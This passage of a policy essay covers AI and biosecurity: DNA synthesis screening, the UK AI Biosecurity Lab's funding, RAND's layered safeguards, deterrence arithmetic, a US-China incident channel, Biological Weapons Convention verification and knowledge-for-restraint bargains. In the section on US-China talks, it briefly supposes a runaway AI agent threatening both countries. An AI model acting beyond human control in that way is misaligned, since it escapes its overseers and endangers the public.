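Zakaria and colleagues cite interviews in 15 African countries in which researchers reported that their suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries had clear rules. Demanding the most advanced screening at once could drive small suppliers in poorer countries out of the system. Zakaria and colleagues would begin with basic sequence and identity checks, then raise the standard. Suppliers can use a baseline screening tool from IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, so they don't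 have to develop their own.

Synthesis screening is easier to verify than most measures in biology. An inspector can test a supplier by placing an order, without touring its laboratories or seeing its records. But a government that wanted biological weapons could make its own DNA, so screening mainly protects against people who have to buy it.

### Paying for defence

Defensive research also helps whether or not rivals slow down. The United Kingdom's AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of public money and is part of a £165 million national initiative. According to the Hindustan Times, the Lab's job is to speed up work on diseases, medicines and vaccines, and to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic can contribute without giving up any lead, because neither has to withhold a product.

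The two companies have committed up to £200 million, so as much as two-thirds of the Lab's resources could come from businesses whose models it may need to criticise. Free use of models would help the Lab's scientists, but less than cash would, because they could spend cash on laboratory equipment or a competitor's model. The Lab's findings will be more credible if the companies can't withdraw their support after an unwelcome result.

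RAND has proposed a nine-part strategy, on the view that no single safeguard can stop people from using AI to develop weapons. According to the Hindustan Times, the strategy's layers are access restrictions, precursor screening, misuse detection, and deterrence and response. If three layers each stopped half of all attempts, and their failures were unrelated, one attempt in eight would get through. In practice, the failures are often related. A country with no screening law may also have little ability to detect misuse, and an attacker would choose to work there.

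RAND includes deterrence because access controls won't stop a capable state. Such a state can employ virologists, train its own models and make its own DNA without relying on an American AI company or a commercial DNA supplier. Other governments therefore have to persuade it that an attack would fail or bring retaliation.

Suppose a state values an attack at 10 and the harm from retaliation at 50. The threat of retaliation deters the state if it expects more than a 20 percent chance of being identified. If better vaccines and hospitals reduce the value of the attack to 4, a chance of just over 8 percent is enough. Defence can therefore compensate for weak attribution, which is useful in biology because a deliberate outbreak may look natural. Neither defence nor attribution would deter a group that doesn't expect to survive, or prevent an accident.

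Defensive work can itself be dual-use, including studies of how viruses evade immunity and the development of better screening software. A program that could reliably identify dangerous sequences, even unfamiliar ones, would improve every supplier's checks, but a hostile user could run it on their own designs to see which were worth making. NIST will therefore have to protect the most revealing parts of its tests while still letting suppliers use the software.

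The objection applies to some defences much more than others. Clean air in hospitals, stocks of masks and spare vaccine factories protect against many diseases and give an attacker almost no useful knowledge. An attacker can learn a great deal from research that creates or ranks dangerous variants, which is also the Research most likely to worsen the security dilemma. A government that wants protection without alarming its neighbours could spend most of its money on the broad defences and allow research on dangerous variants only when a specific vaccine or test depends on it.

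### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. The channel could help if a runaway AI agent or a suspicious outbreak threatened both countries and each needed to know quickly whether the other had caused it. But neither side can verify that the other reports everything, and a government gains by staying silent about an embarrassing accident unless it expects the truth to come out anyway.

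ChinaTalk proposes putting synthesis screening on the agenda of the talks and distinguishes two kinds of cooperation. In contingent cooperation, such as arms control, each side limits itself only if the other does, because keeping its promise while the other cheated would leave it weaker. In demonstrated cooperation, each side does something it wants to do anyway and shows the other that it has done so. A record of such steps can build trust.

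A limit on training frontier models would be contingent, since a country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive lead. Screening is much closer to the second kind. If China made its suppliers screen and the United States did not, China would still be less likely to have a dangerous order filled on its own territory, and would lose only a few sales. But screening at home can't fully protect a country, because an outbreak that starts elsewhere can cross its borders. Each government therefore still has a reason to press the other to screen.

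### Verifying the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention could give screening a legal basis in countries that have no law on it. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that the treaty already covers synthetic DNA and requires its members to adopt control measures, including screening. This reading seems reasonable, since members must prevent anyone on their territory from acquiring biological weapons. But the treaty doesn't mention screening, and it has no inspectors to check whether a government has acted.

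Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Such a system might search scientific papers, trade records, satellite images and states' own declarations for laboratories whose purchases don't fit their stated work, and it could examine far more material than human analysts can.

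This is difficult even for an accurate system when violations are rare. Suppose the world had 10,000 relevant laboratories, five of which were breaking the treaty, and the system flagged 80 percent of violators and 2 percent of the others. It would flag four violators and about 200 compliant laboratories. Investigators would have a much shorter list to check, but a flag would be poor grounds for an accusation, since only about one in 50 flagged laboratories would be breaking the treaty.

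Someone would still have to visit the 204 laboratories, and the treaty gives nobody the power to do so. States would also have to trust the system's developer and data. A violator could file false declarations or keep suspicious purchases off the record, and an honest state might fear that a rival had built the system to spy on its drug companies. AI could make inspections more efficient, but only if governments agreed to them.

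The treaty's working group has been trying to reach one, but it was still sharply divided after its August session. In *Voluntary Weapons Control*, van der Kley (2026) offers a reason for the slow progress. Biological weapons have traditionally been ineffective on the battlefield, so states have limited interest in regulating the technologies behind them, and private companies control most of those technologies. Governments may therefore find it easier to agree on rules for DNA suppliers than on inspections of military laboratories.

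### Sharing knowledge in exchange for restraint

Game theorists have also considered a bargain in which the leader in a technology shares useful knowledge if the laggard gives up a dangerous line of work. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is based on a similar exchange, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Such a bargain could benefit both sides when the laggard's work threatens everyone, because the leader removes a risk to itself and the laggard gains knowledge it would have struggled to develop alone.

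The laggard might take the leader's knowledge and secretly continue the forbidden research. Suppose the knowledge is worth 100 to the laggard, and the secret research is worth 3 a year. If the leader hands over all the knowledge at the start, it has nothing left to withhold, so the laggard cheats. If the leader instead provides knowledge worth 10 a year for ten years and stops when it discovers cheating, a laggard that cheats in the first year risks losing the remaining 90. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss is 9, which is more than the 3 gained by cheating that year, so the laggard does better by keeping its promise.

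The incentive to comply weakens as fewer deliveries remain. With only two years of deliveries left, the expected loss from cheating falls to 2 and the laggard does better by cheating, so the exchange must have no fixed end. The incentive also depends heavily on the chance of detection. If that chance is 2 percent instead of 10, the expected loss in the first year is only 1.8, and the laggard cheats from the beginning.

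Violations are harder to detect in biology than in nuclear technology. Inspectors can measure uranium and look for missing material, but someone can grow a virus from a tiny sample. Knowledge that a leader shares with a laggard could also help the laggard do the research that their agreement forbids. The leader could lower that risk by supplying finished vaccines, diagnostic tests and safety equipment instead, although a laggard that wants its own industry would value these less than the methods for making them.

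Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention creates a further difficulty because it gives members a right to exchange biological knowledge for peaceful purposes without requiring inspections. A leading state that offered to share only with states that accepted inspectors would be attaching a new condition to something many governments believe it already owes them. The offer would have to include something extra, such as early access to new vaccines or to advanced AI models for medical research.
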